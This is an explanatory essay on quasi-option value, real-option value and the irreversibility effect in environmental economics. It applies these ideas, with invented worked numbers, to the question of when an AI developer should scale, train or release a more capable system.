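# Quasi-option value and the irreversibility effect in decisions to scale AI

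## Scaling AI as a decision under uncertainty

A company developing artificial intelligence (AI) can start a larger training run now or later, without knowing beforehand in either case whether the resulting system will be safe. Economists have studied such choices since the 1970s, beginning with dams and forests. When an action is irreversible and more information about its consequences is still to come, holding back has a value that an ordinary sum of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value. A related result, the irreversibility effect, is that someone who expects to learn more later should commit less today to anything irreversible. Whether this supports slowing AI depends on conditions that hold fairly well for a dam but may or may not hold for a training run.

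### What a developer decides

A developer trains a model by feeding data through a very large network of numerical parameters and adjusting those parameters until the model performs well, which takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. More chips, data and time have tended to produce more capable models, hence the term "scaling". A scaling decision is any choice to train, use internally or release an AI system more capable than those that exist.

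Training, internal use and release are separate commitments. Training uses up money and computing time, and it produces a file of parameters that somebody could steal or copy. In internal use, the trained system writes code or runs experiments inside the company, where its mistakes affect the company's own computers first. Release gives outsiders access. The company can switch off access that it sells through its own servers, but if it publishes the parameters for download, it cannot retrieve the copies.

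The developer also knows different things at each point. Before training, it can only extrapolate from earlier and smaller systems. After training, it can test the system, and after some months of internal use it has a record of how the system behaved on real work. A good reason to delay release may therefore not be a reason to delay training, and vice versa.

### A training run in numbers

Suppose a developer can scale an AI system in period one or wait until period two to decide. Scaling in period one brings an immediate benefit of 10. In period two, the scaled system turns out to be either safe, with a benefit of 100, or dangerous, with a loss of 500. The developer puts the chance of danger at one in ten. Waiting brings no benefit in period one, but the developer can still scale in period two, with the same two possible outcomes. The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units, and cover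 benefits and harms to everyone affected, not just the developer's profit.

The expected value of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The expected value of scaling now is 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50. Never scaling is worth 0, so by this measure the developer should go ahead.

Discounting reduces the value of later payoffs. At a rate of 10 percent a year, 110 next year is worth as much as 100 today, since 100 invested today could grow to 110 by then. The training-run figures omit discounting for simplicity. Discounting at 10 percent per period would lower the value of scaling now from 50 to about 46.

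Updating means revising a probability when evidence comes in. Suppose a safety test flags 80 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them. The other 900 are safe, and the test flags 90 of them. A flagged system is therefore dangerous with probability 80/170, or about 47 percent. A system that passes is dangerous with probability 20/830, or about 2.4 percent.

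Evidence is useful here only if it can change what the developer does. With 100 to gain and 500 to lose, scaling in period two has a positive expected value as long as the chance of danger is below one in six. A flag raises the estimate well above that threshold. A weaker test, whose worst result raised the estimate from 10 percent to 15 percent, would provide some information about the system but have no value for this decision, because the developer would scale whatever the result.

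The last tool is the difference between a plan fixed today and a plan that can respond to new information. "Wait, then scale in period two" is a fixed plan, and it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40. "Wait, then scale only if the system proves safe" is a responsive plan. If the developer will know by period two whether the system is safe, the responsive plan is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. If V is the payoff from scaling in period two and E denotes expected value, the best fixed plan after waiting is worth max{E[V], 0} and the responsive plan is worth E[max{V, 0}]. These values can differ because the developer averages over the outcomes before choosing a fixed plan, whereas a responsive plan lets it choose separately for each outcome before averaging.

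Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes three kinds of decision maker. The first believes the choice is now or never. The second knows it can postpone but expects no new information. The third, the most sophisticated, expects new information and plans to use it. In the training-run example, holding back in period one is worth 0 to the first kind of developer, 40 to the second and 90 to the third. Scaling now is worth 50 to all three, because it leaves no later choice. So only the third should hold back, although all three agree on every payoff and on the probability of danger.

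The same gap appears in ordinary business decisions, with discounting included. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 this year. From next year on it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and the firm cannot get its $800 back. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields $386, even though the firm gives up this year's sale. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the lost sale then outweighs the benefit of avoiding a bad investment.

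### Irreversibility, uncertainty and information still to come

The case for waiting in these examples requires three conditions together. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual of cost-benefit analysis, lists them as uncertainty, irreversibility, and waiting and learning. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, give nearly the same list but describe the third condition as flexibility in timing, which lets an investor wait for new information. The information has to arrive while the choice is still open. A firm whose patent is about to expire, one of Pindyck's cases, may learn a great deal next year and be unable to use any of it.

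An action is irreversible if it is impossible to undo, or so difficult or expensive to undo that nobody would. Traeger's model represents this with a single constraint that land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. In practice, irreversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD chapter notes that a cleared primary forest may grow back as a secondary forest that looks much the same but has a different ecology.

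Taking the ingredients away one at a time from the training-run example gives the following values.

| Case | Scale now | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients present | 10 + 90 − 50 = 50 | 90 |
| Scaling is reversible | 10 + 90 + 0 = 100 | 90 |
| No uncertainty: the system is certainly safe | 10 + 100 = 110 | 100 |
| No news before period two | 10 + 90 − 50 = 50 | 90 − 50 = 40 |

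If scaling is reversible, the developer can scale at once, collect the 10, and, if the news is bad, switch the system off at the start of period two before it does any damage. The news is still valuable, but waiting adds nothing because the developer gets the news and can act on it either way.

If there is no uncertainty, there is nothing to learn by waiting. The table shows a system that everyone knows to be safe. If everyone knew it to be dangerous, the developer would refuse to scale it both today and tomorrow, so delaying the decision would be no better than refusing outright.

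If no new information arrives, the developer faces the same odds in period two as in period one. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance. Fisher and Krutilla (1983) argue in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* that continued preservation is more likely to be the best use of a natural area when time brings information about its benefits. One of their examples is a wild perennial relative of corn, which botanists found in a remote part of Mexico that was due for development.

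In each of the three incomplete cases, waiting loses the 10 that the developer would have earned in period one. The information gained by waiting outweighs that loss only when all three ingredients are present, and even then the result depends on the numbers. With all three present, if scaling early earned 60 instead of 10, scaling now would be worth 100 and waiting only 90.

The case for waiting does not depend on a dislike of risk. The developer in the example considers a one-in-ten chance of losing 500 as bad as a certain loss of 50, yet it still does better by waiting. A developer that disliked risk would have an additional, separate reason for caution.

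### Dams and wilderness

The argument grew out of American disputes over dams. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, traces them to 1906, when San Francisco asked to flood the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite for its water supply, and won after a seven-year fight. Economists later applied cost-benefit analysis to such projects, but they counted power, flood control and navigation and treated wilderness as outside economics. John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, did the same in a 1958 book that covered Hells Canyon, a gorge on the Snake River, but by 1967 he had changed his mind. Krutilla (1967) warned of large and often irreversible changes to the American landscape, and argued that development rules out later preservation, while preservation keeps both options open. The same year, the US Supreme Court sent a licence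 for another Hells Canyon dam back to the regulator, partly because nobody had properly examined whether deferring construction would serve the public better.

Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, then counted the loss of the flooded canyon as a cost of the dam. In one of their central cases, preservation had to be worth only about $80,000 in its first year to match the dam over time, because they expected the benefits of preservation to grow and those of the dam to shrink. They estimated the actual first-year benefit at about $900,000. They also showed that it can be right to hold off on a project that is worthwhile today if one would soon want to reverse it and could not. Their model included irreversibility but treated future trends as known, so there was no new information to wait for. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation,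 Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, added uncertainty about environmental costs and found that it generally favours some restriction of the activity that causes them. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, reached the same idea independently.

### The same reasoning in the AI debate

Similar reasoning runs through the public argument over AI, mostly without the economists' vocabulary. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter contains each of the three ingredients: systems that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control", a possible loss of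 control over civilisation, and a period in which laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols and submit to independent audits. The proposed pause applied to training rather than release, and the signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general. They also quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute lists under September 2025, sets no fixed term and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and strong public support for it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should coordinate on how fast they advance.

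## Why waiting has extra value when an action cannot be undone

In the training-run example, scaling now has a positive expected value, yet the developer does better by waiting. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed in 1974 that this follows from a general rule. When an irreversible choice is all or nothing, and new information will arrive whatever one chooses, the prospect of that information can strengthen the case for waiting but never weaken it. The proof needs a two-period model and one inequality.

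### A model with two periods

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the model in notation that Michael Hanemann, an economist at Berkeley, had introduced to make the 1974 papers easier to follow. A planner controls a tract of wild land and decides in each of two periods how much of it to develop. Development is permanent. The planner develops a share d₁ of the tract in period one and adds a share d₂ in period two. Neither share can be negative, and together they cannot exceed 1, the whole tract.

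The planner knows the benefits of period one, B₁(d₁). The benefits of period two, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depend on the total share of land developed and on θ, which is unknown in period one. For example, θ could be the medical value of a plant that grows on the land. Both functions include the gains from development and the benefits of the land left wild.

Two further assumptions keep the result simple. The first is that each hectare adds the same amount to benefits, so if developing one hectare is worthwhile, developing all of them is too, and the planner chooses between developing none of the land (0) and all of it (1). The second is that the planner learns the same things about θ whether or not the land is developed. Fisher and Hanemann defend the second assumption for wild land, arguing that people discover the value of a species by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. It is less obviously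 true of AI, since a developer may learn some things about a system only by building it, but the training-run example still uses it here.

In that example, d₁ = 1 means scaling now. The period-one benefits are B₁(1) = 10 and B₁(0) = 0. In period two, B₂(1, θ) is 100 if the system is safe and −500 if it is dangerous, and B₂(0, θ) is 0 in both cases.

### Deriving quasi-option value

Suppose first that the planner will learn nothing about θ before period two. A planner who holds back in period one must then choose between developing and preserving on the basis of averages, and holding back is worth

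V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Now suppose that the planner will learn θ at the start of period two. Holding back is then worth

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Developing at once is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] with or without the news, because by the time the news arrives the planner has nothing left to decide. Quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of holding back:

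Quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V∗(0) = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

For the training run, waiting without news is worth 40 and waiting with news is worth 90, so quasi-option value is 50.

This difference cannot be negative, because a planner who learns θ can ignore it. For every value of θ, the better of the two payoffs is at least as high as the payoff of the plan the planner would have fixed in advance, so the same is true on average. The difference is zero only if the plan fixed in advance is the best choice for every possible θ, so that learning θ gives no reason to change it.

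Fisher and Hanemann reach the same conclusion through Jensen's inequality. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least as high as its value at the average. Let x be the payoff from scaling in period two. The function max{x, 0} is zero for losses and rises one for one with gains, so its graph bends upward at zero. In the training-run example, x is −500 or 100, with an average of 40. At x = 40, the graph's height is 40, while the straight line between the two possible outcomes, from (−500, 0) to (100, 100), has a height of 90. The gap of 50 is the quasi-option value. If the two outcomes were 20 and 100, both would lie to the right of the bend, so the line would run along the graph and there would be no gap.

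The quasi-option value of 50 is also the expected loss that the informed developer avoids, 0.1 × 500. It does not depend on the gain of 100, because a developer without news would also scale in period two and collect that gain. If the gain doubled to 200, quasi-option value would still be 50.

When the chance of danger is above one in six, the news is valuable for a different reason. A developer without it would refuse to scale in period two, so the news helps by identifying safe systems that the developer would otherwise have given up. At a 50 percent chance of danger, quasi-option value is 0.5 × 100 = 50, the same as at 10 percent. It peaks at about 83 when the chance is one in six, where a developer without news is indifferent between scaling and refusing. Quasi-option value therefore measures how much the choice could benefit from news, rather than how dangerous the technology is.

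The model assumes that the planner learns θ exactly, but waiting can also have extra value when the information is imperfect. Suppose the developer waits for the safety test described earlier, which flags 80 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones, and scales only if the system passes. The system has a 0.81 probability of being safe and passing, and a 0.02 probability of being dangerous and passing, so waiting is worth 0.81 × 100 − 0.02 × 500 = 71. Quasi-option value falls from 50 to 31, but waiting still beats scaling now. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) gives the general result that a more informative source of evidence is worth at least as much as a less informative one to every decision maker, whatever their attitude to risk.

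### From the value to the decision

Suppose that development looks at least as good as preservation on average in period two, as scaling does in the training-run example. A planner who expects no news should develop in period one if B₁(1) is greater than B₁(0), since the expected benefits of period two are the same either way. A planner who expects news should develop in period one only if B₁(1) exceeds B₁(0) by more than the quasi-option value. In the example, the developer gains 10 by scaling early and the quasi-option value is 50, so it should scale early if it expects no news and wait if it expects news.

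Quasi-option value is never negative, so the prospect of learning can change a decision to develop into a decision to wait, but not the reverse. This is the irreversibility effect for an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann found in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some conclusions about option value need changing when the planner can develop any fraction of the land.

The effect holds even though new information may favour development. In Graham-Tomasi's example, better research may show that standing tropical rainforests are less valuable than people now believe, yet the prospect of that research is still a reason to conserve more of them today. An owner who waits can still cut the forest down if the research lowers its estimated value, but an owner who has already cut it down cannot act on a finding that it was worth more.

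### What Arrow and Fisher proved, and what Henry proved

Both 1974 results were aimed at the common shortcut of replacing each uncertain quantity with its expected value and then proceeding as if the future were known. Arrow and Fisher begin with a complaint by the economist Allen Kneese that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of probability as a certainty. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) conceded that the shortcut might seem irrational but had been the practice of "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author".

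*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) compares how the 1974 papers defined their results. Arrow and Fisher described quasi-option value as a reduction in the net benefits of development, so an analyst can enter it in a cost-benefit calculation alongside costs such as concrete and benefits such as electricity.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their expected values will choose the irreversible option more often than is optimal, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. This result gives the direction of an error in decisions, whereas Arrow and Fisher's identifies an amount missing from the accounts. A planner can therefore know that the usual method is biased towards building roads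 without knowing by how much. The practical setting was typical of Henry, who spent the 1970s publishing theory while also making detailed case studies of environmental decisions (Linnemer, 2026, *Man of Merit*).

Krutilla and Fisher gave a definition in 1975 based on the adjustment that would lead someone who ignores future learning to make the right choice. Graham-Tomasi calls this adjustment the quasi-option tax. A developer that knows it can postpone but ignores the coming news scales now for any immediate benefit, while one that takes the news into account scales now only if the immediate benefit exceeds 50. A tax of 50 on scaling in period one would make the developer that ignores the news choose correctly, whatever the immediate benefit. In the all-or-nothing model the tax equals quasi-option value, but Graham-Tomasi shows that the two differ when the planner can develop part of the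 land.

### Three values that are easy to confuse

Quasi-option value compares waiting with news to waiting without news. In the training-run example it is 90 − 40 = 50.

The value of information is the value of the best plan with news minus the value of the best plan without it. The best plan with news is to wait, which is worth 90, and the best plan without news is to scale now, which is worth 50, so the value of information is 40.

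Real-option value comes from *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It is how much more a developer can obtain when it expects news and can choose now or later than when it must choose now or never. The developer can obtain 90 in the first case and 50 in the second, so real-option value is also 40. This equals the quasi-option value of 50 minus the 10 that the developer gives up by postponing.

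The value of information and real-option value are equal here only because of the numbers used in this example. Changing only the benefit of scaling in period one makes them differ.

| Benefit of scaling in period one | Scale now | Wait, no news | Wait, with news | Quasi-option value | Value of information | Real-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 30 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
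| 60 | 100 | 40 | 90 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Quasi-option value is 50 in every row because it compares two versions of waiting, and a developer that waits never receives the period-one benefit. Fisher and Hanemann call it a conditional value of information, meaning the value of the news to someone who has already decided to wait. They show that it is never less than the ordinary value of information.

If scaling early costs 10, perhaps because chips are about to become cheaper, the developer should wait whether or not news is coming. The news is then worth 50 under either definition. In 1980 the economist Jon Conrad argued that quasi-option value and the value of information are the same thing, and gave a numerical example where they were equal. Graham-Tomasi explains that Conrad had implicitly assumed a case like this one, where preservation is the right choice in period one with or without the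 prospect of news.

If scaling early earns 60, the developer should scale now even if it expects news that will remove all uncertainty. The news then has no value, because the developer will have acted before it arrives. Quasi-option value is still 50, since it measures what the news would have been worth if the developer had waited.

### The dispute over equivalence

Environmental economists and investment theorists had developed their option values separately, and after Dixit and Pindyck's book appeared it was natural to ask whether the two were the same. In the 1997 paper, whose journal version appeared in 2000, Fisher argued that they were. Equivalence was attractive partly because it would let environmental economists use Dixit and Pindyck's results, which drew on the theory of financial options.

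Fisher rewrote Dixit and Pindyck's formulas in terms of development and preservation. In their framework, the alternative to investing is doing nothing, which is worth zero. Fisher replaced this zero with the value of not developing in period one, including the freedom to develop in period two without new information. He then had two expressions, one with new information and one without, each taking the larger of the value of developing now and the value of holding back. He subtracted one from the other, cancelled the shared terms, and was left with E[max] − max[E], the formula for quasi-option value.

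The cancellation fails with the training-run figures. The larger value is max{50, 40} = 50 without news and max{50, 90} = 90 with news. The difference is 40, but Fisher's final formula gives 50. The terms cancel only if holding back is the better choice both with and without news. Here, without news, the developer gains 10 by scaling now instead of holding back, which accounts for the gap between the two results.

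Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, rejected Fisher's claim and identified flaws in its proof. They divided real-option value into quasi-option value and a postponement value unrelated to uncertainty. Postponement value is the value of waiting without new information minus the value of acting now. In the training-run example, it is 40 − 50 = −10. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 50 gives a real-option value of 40.

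Their division of real-option value into postponement value and quasi-option value assumes that waiting is better than acting now if waiting brings news, and that acting now is better than never acting. If scaling early earns 60, the first assumption fails. Postponement value is then 40 − 100 = −60, and adding it to the quasi-option value of 50 gives −10. But real-option value cannot be negative, because a developer that is free to wait can still choose to scale now.

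Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, gives a relation that holds in every case. It uses two more quantities. Net present value is the value of acting now less the value of never acting, which is 50 in the training-run example. Simple option value is what it is worth to be able to act later, without news, instead of never acting, which is 40. Traeger's relation is

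Real-option value equals quasi-option value plus simple option value, minus net present value if that is positive. If acting now is worth more than waiting and receiving news, the difference between the two is added.

With the original figures, this is 50 + 40 − 50 − 0 = 40. If scaling early earns 60, it is 50 + 40 − 100 + 10 = 0. The last term cancels the −10 that the other terms add up to, because the developer would choose not to wait.

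The relation gives two decision rules. An investor who uses real-option value waits if it is positive and otherwise follows the ordinary net-present-value rule. An investor who uses quasi-option value acts now only if net present value exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. Traeger considers real-option value the more direct guide to the decision, and the other two values together more useful for seeing what the investor would gain by learning and lose by waiting.

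Leaving out simple option value can reverse the advice. With the imperfect safety test, quasi-option value is 31 and the net present value of scaling now is 50. A developer comparing only these two figures would scale now. But a developer that waits can still scale in period two, and that option is worth 40 even without the test. Waiting is therefore worth 71 in total, compared with 50 for scaling now, so the developer should wait.

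### A positive quasi-option value does not mean that waiting is best

The opposite mistake is to conclude that one should wait because quasi-option value is positive. It is positive whenever new information might change the later decision, which is true of most uncertain projects, including many that people are right to start today.

Suppose the chance of danger in the training-run example were 1 percent instead of 10. Scaling now would be worth 10 + 99 − 5 = 104, and waiting for perfect news would be worth 99. Quasi-option value would be 5, the expected loss the developer could avoid by waiting for the news, but the developer would give up 10 by waiting. With these payoffs, waiting for perfect news is worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeds 2 percent. With the imperfect test, the chance has to exceed about 5 percent, because the test misses some dangerous systems and rejects some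 safe ones.

Impatience, like a large immediate benefit, can make acting now better than waiting. One of Traeger's examples is a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Starting today has an expected value of 1. An investor who waits a period and learns the outcome will start only if the return is 4. Waiting therefore gives an even chance of gaining 3, which has an expected value of 1.5 before discounting. Quasi-option value is positive at any discount rate, but waiting is better only if the rate is below 50 percent per period. If a firm discounts more heavily than that, perhaps because its product will soon be obsolete, the information is not valuable enough to justify the delay.

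An argument for delay therefore needs an estimate of what delay costs as well as a reason to expect useful news.

### Why the result does not need risk aversion

Quasi-option value is 50 in the training-run example even though the developer is indifferent to risk, so it is not a premium for risk aversion (dislike of risk).

Economists also use Jensen's inequality to explain risk aversion, but they apply it to a different function. A risk-averse person gets less satisfaction from each additional dollar than from the one before, so the graph of satisfaction against money bends downwards, and a gamble gives less satisfaction on average than receiving its average payoff for certain. Quasi-option value comes from the upward bend in max{x, 0}, which exists because the developer can decline to scale when x is negative, whatever its attitude to risk. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the benefits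 in their model can be measured in money or satisfaction. A risk-averse planner can use satisfaction throughout, and quasi-option value will still be zero or more.

Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their concept from "option value", a term the economist Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. Weisbrod meant the extra value people place on keeping a good available when they are unsure whether they will want it. Graham-Tomasi recounts that later research traced this value to risk aversion. It involves no learning over time, and Fisher notes that it can be positive or negative. Many later authors dropped the "quasi", so "option value" in an environmental study can now mean either concept.

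### Do people respond to the prospect of information?

The irreversibility effect describes what a rational planner should do. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) tested whether people behave this way. Student subjects first made a choice framed as a portfolio decision, which determined how much flexibility they would have in a later choice framed as an investment decision. The experimenters varied how much information subjects could expect before the later choice and observed how flexible a position they took beforehand.

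Subjects who expected more information chose more flexible positions, which Rauchs and Willinger describe as strong support for Henry's result. They also ran an experiment on the subjects' attitudes to risk, which matters because someone who dislikes risk might choose a flexible position for that reason alone.

A companion article, *Experiments on Sequential Decision-Making* (1996), concluded that the effect is also compatible with behaviour that does not maximise expected utility, the standard economic model of rational choice. People may keep their options open when they expect news without calculating anything like E[max] − max[E]. This makes the effect more plausible as a description of ordinary behaviour, but it also means that a response in the right direction is not evidence that its size is right. A student who became only slightly more cautious when the theory called for a large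 change would still count as support for it. The experiment also involved individuals choosing for themselves in a stylised financial problem, which differs from a company or a government deciding whether to build something.

### How large is quasi-option value in practice?

Fisher and Hanemann made one of the few numerical estimates of the extra value of waiting, using a wild perennial relative of corn that botanists had found in Mexico. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year, so a perennial variety could be cheaper to grow. They combined published estimates of American supply and demand for corn with their own assumptions about the plant. In the best case, a new variety would lower the price at which farmers begin to supply corn from about $1.97 a bushel to $1.25, for a benefit of $6.82 billion. They put the chance of any benefit at one in four. For developing the land, they assumed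 a maximum benefit of $7 billion and a 90 percent chance of some benefit.

On these assumptions, the expected future benefit was $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Quasi-option value was $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop the land at once only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored the possibility of learning would develop it if the current benefits of development were any larger than those of preservation.

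The estimate is about a tenth of the expected benefit of development and more than two-fifths of the expected benefit of preservation. It shows that quasi-option value can be substantial even when development looks four times as valuable on average, because preservation still turns out better in some cases. It is not evidence of what this habitat was worth. Fisher and Hanemann call the example partly hypothetical and admit to "cheating", because botanists had already found the plant, which removed one of the main uncertainties.

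A decision-maker can hold back from an irreversible action and still take a more flexible one. Denant-Boèmont and Hammiche (2000), in *Information Gains of the Policy Maker*, compared a motorway, which they treated as irreversible, with a rail project that would let the government postpone its decision on the motorway. In such a case, quasi-option value is an additional benefit of building the rail project first.

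Estimates of quasi-option value are scarce because they require information that planners seldom have. An ordinary cost-benefit study needs the expected benefits of each option. Quasi-option value also depends on how those benefits vary from case to case, what the planner will have learned by a given date, and how the planner would respond to each possible finding. For a natural area, Fisher and Hanemann write, someone would have to study the site, list its species, and guess the chance that any of them will prove useful. By the time researchers have done this well, they may have resolved much of the uncertainty that made waiting valuable.

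Environmental economists often use surveys instead, asking members of the public what they would pay to protect a place. Fisher and Hanemann considered using surveys here but concluded that the respondent would have to be the planner, who would be asked how much they would pay for information about future benefits if they had not already developed the land. They conceded that this question is complicated. They also warned that the planner's answer could differ from the amount they would accept to go without the information, which would leave two estimates of the same value.

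An estimate can also depend heavily on a single uncertain input. Suppose two analysts of the training run agreed on everything except the chance of danger, which one put at 1 percent and the other at one in six. Their quasi-option values would differ by a factor of more than sixteen.

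## How much to commit when scale can be chosen by degrees

The 1974 results cover all-or-nothing choices, but an AI developer can also scale by degrees, such as by training its next system with two, ten or a hundred times the computing power of the last one. The prospect of learning may then raise or lower how much the developer should scale today.

### Scaling part of the way

Suppose the developer in the training-run example can choose any share s of full scale in period one, then add to it but not reduce it in period two. The later gain of 100 and loss of 500 are proportional to the final scale. The immediate benefit is 10√s, which is still 10 at full scale but has diminishing returns, so a quarter of the scale gives half the benefit.

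A developer that expects no news will go to full scale in period two anyway, since the expected payoff is positive. Starting early adds no expected loss, so it chooses s = 1. A developer that expects to learn the truth will stop at s if the system is dangerous, so each unit of early scale adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 500 = 50. It should scale until the benefit of the next unit, 5/√s, has fallen to 50, which happens at s = 0.01. If it expects only the imperfect safety test, each unit of early scale adds an expected loss of 31, and the best share is about 0.026. These expected losses per unit of 0, 31 and 50 are the quasi-option values from the all-or-nothing case.

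The irreversibility effect still holds when scale can be chosen by degrees, and the prospect of better information lowers today's scale further. The tiny shares depend on assuming that a system scaled 1 percent of the way does 1 percent of the harm. If a dangerous ability appeared only above a certain size, a developer that knew that size could scale freely up to it.

### What "better information" means

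The claim that better information lowers today's choice of scale requires a way to rank sources of information. Economists use the statistician David Blackwell's 1951 definition, under which one source is more informative than another if every decision maker, whatever the stakes, does at least as well with the first.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives several equivalent versions of this definition. In one, the worse source is a "garbling" of the better one, meaning you could produce its results by adding noise to the better source's results. A clerk who misreports one safety test in ten at random garbles the test. In another version, the better source spreads later beliefs more widely around the same starting point. The imperfect test moves the estimated chance of danger from 10 percent to either 47 or 2.4 percent, while a perfect test moves it to 100 or 0. Both pairs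 average 10 percent when weighted by the probability of each result.

By Jensen's inequality, a wider spread raises the average of any convex function of the belief, or leaves it unchanged. The opposite holds for concave functions.

Blackwell's definition leaves many pairs of information sources unranked. Suppose test A catches every dangerous system but also flags half of the safe ones, while test B never flags a safe system but misses half of the dangerous ones. In the all-or-nothing training run, waiting for test A is worth 45 and waiting for test B is worth 65. If the possible loss were 5,000 instead of 500, waiting for test A would still be worth 45, but waiting for test B would be worth nothing, because even a system that passed it would be too risky to scale. By Blackwell's definition, a year of extra research therefore provides better information only if it would help, or at least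 not hurt, whatever was at stake.

### Epstein's theorem

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives the general result. A decision maker chooses an amount x today, observes a signal, revises a belief p about the state of the world, and then chooses again from the options that x leaves open. Let J(x, p) be the expected payoff from the best second choice, including anything earned today, and let J′(x, p) be the marginal value of x, the amount that one more unit today adds to J.

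Better information never raises the best x if J′ is concave in p, and never lowers it if J′ is convex in p. If J′ is neither concave nor convex, some less informative signals would lead to a higher x and others to a lower one.

The proof is short. Let x\* be the best amount for someone who expects the better signal. At x\*, gains and losses from one more unit balance, so the average of J′ over the beliefs that the signal might produce is zero. Now replace the signal with a worse one, which spreads beliefs less widely. Write p for a belief after the better signal and r for a belief after the worse one. If J′ is concave, then

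0 = E[J′(x\*, p)] ≤ E[J′(x\*, r)].

For the less informed decision maker, another unit at x\* is worth at least its cost. Epstein assumes that J has diminishing returns in x, so their best choice is x\* or more. If J′ is convex, another unit at x\* is worth at most its cost, and their best choice is x\* or less.

In the partial-scaling example, p is the chance of danger, and a unit of scale built early is worth min{0, 100 − 600p} in period two. If p is below one in six, the developer would build that unit in period two anyway, so having it already makes no difference. If p is above one in six, the developer would prefer not to have the unit but cannot remove it. The unit's value is therefore flat and then falls as p rises, which makes it concave in p. Its average is 0 without news, −31 with the imperfect test and −50 with perfect news.

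Epstein found the same pattern for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways. He also noticed that extra detail in the signal affects today's choice only if it separates cases where the planner would want to pave more from cases where the planner would want to restore some farmland. In the partial-scaling example, a finer test that distinguished a 30 percent chance of danger from a 60 percent chance would not change today's scale, because the developer would stop in both cases.

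### When learning favours a larger first step

Now suppose the developer can scale in period two only if it has spent 5 on preparation in period one. The preparation is harmless. Scaling later yields 100 with probability 0.4 and loses 100 with probability 0.6.

Scaling has an expected payoff of −20, so a developer that does not expect to learn more will never scale and should not prepare. A developer that will learn the outcome beforehand scales only if it is good, so preparing is worth 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35. With the imperfect safety test, which passes 90 percent of good systems and 20 percent of bad ones, preparing is worth 36 − 12 − 5 = 19. In both cases, the prospect of learning leads the developer to spend 5 that it cannot recover and would not otherwise have spent.

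Epstein's theorem explains why. If p now denotes the chance of the bad outcome, preparation is worth max{0, 100 − 200p} in period two, before subtracting its cost. This value falls to zero at p = 1/2 and stays there, so it is convex in p.

De Lara (2026) proved in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* that every signal is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another if and only if the first is equivalent to the second plus a separate decision whose payoff adds to the total. Preparation adds such a decision because it lets a developer choose whether to scale in period two, when an unprepared developer would have nothing to decide. In the original training run example, by contrast, scaling early removes a decision.

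Adding a good option to a decision can make information less valuable. In the original example, perfect news is worth 50 to a developer that has waited. Suppose the developer could also release a narrower system that is certainly safe and worth 80. Without news, it would choose the narrower system. With news, it would expect to get 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98, so the news would be worth only 18.

### Which AI investments count as preparation

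The preparation in the example is harmless by itself, and the developer cannot do it after the news arrives. Some real investments nearly meet both conditions. A company can secure a site and a power connection for a data centre, hire people who test models for dangerous abilities, or strengthen its defences against theft. None of this creates a more capable system, and a company that starts only after good news may have to wait a long time before it can scale.

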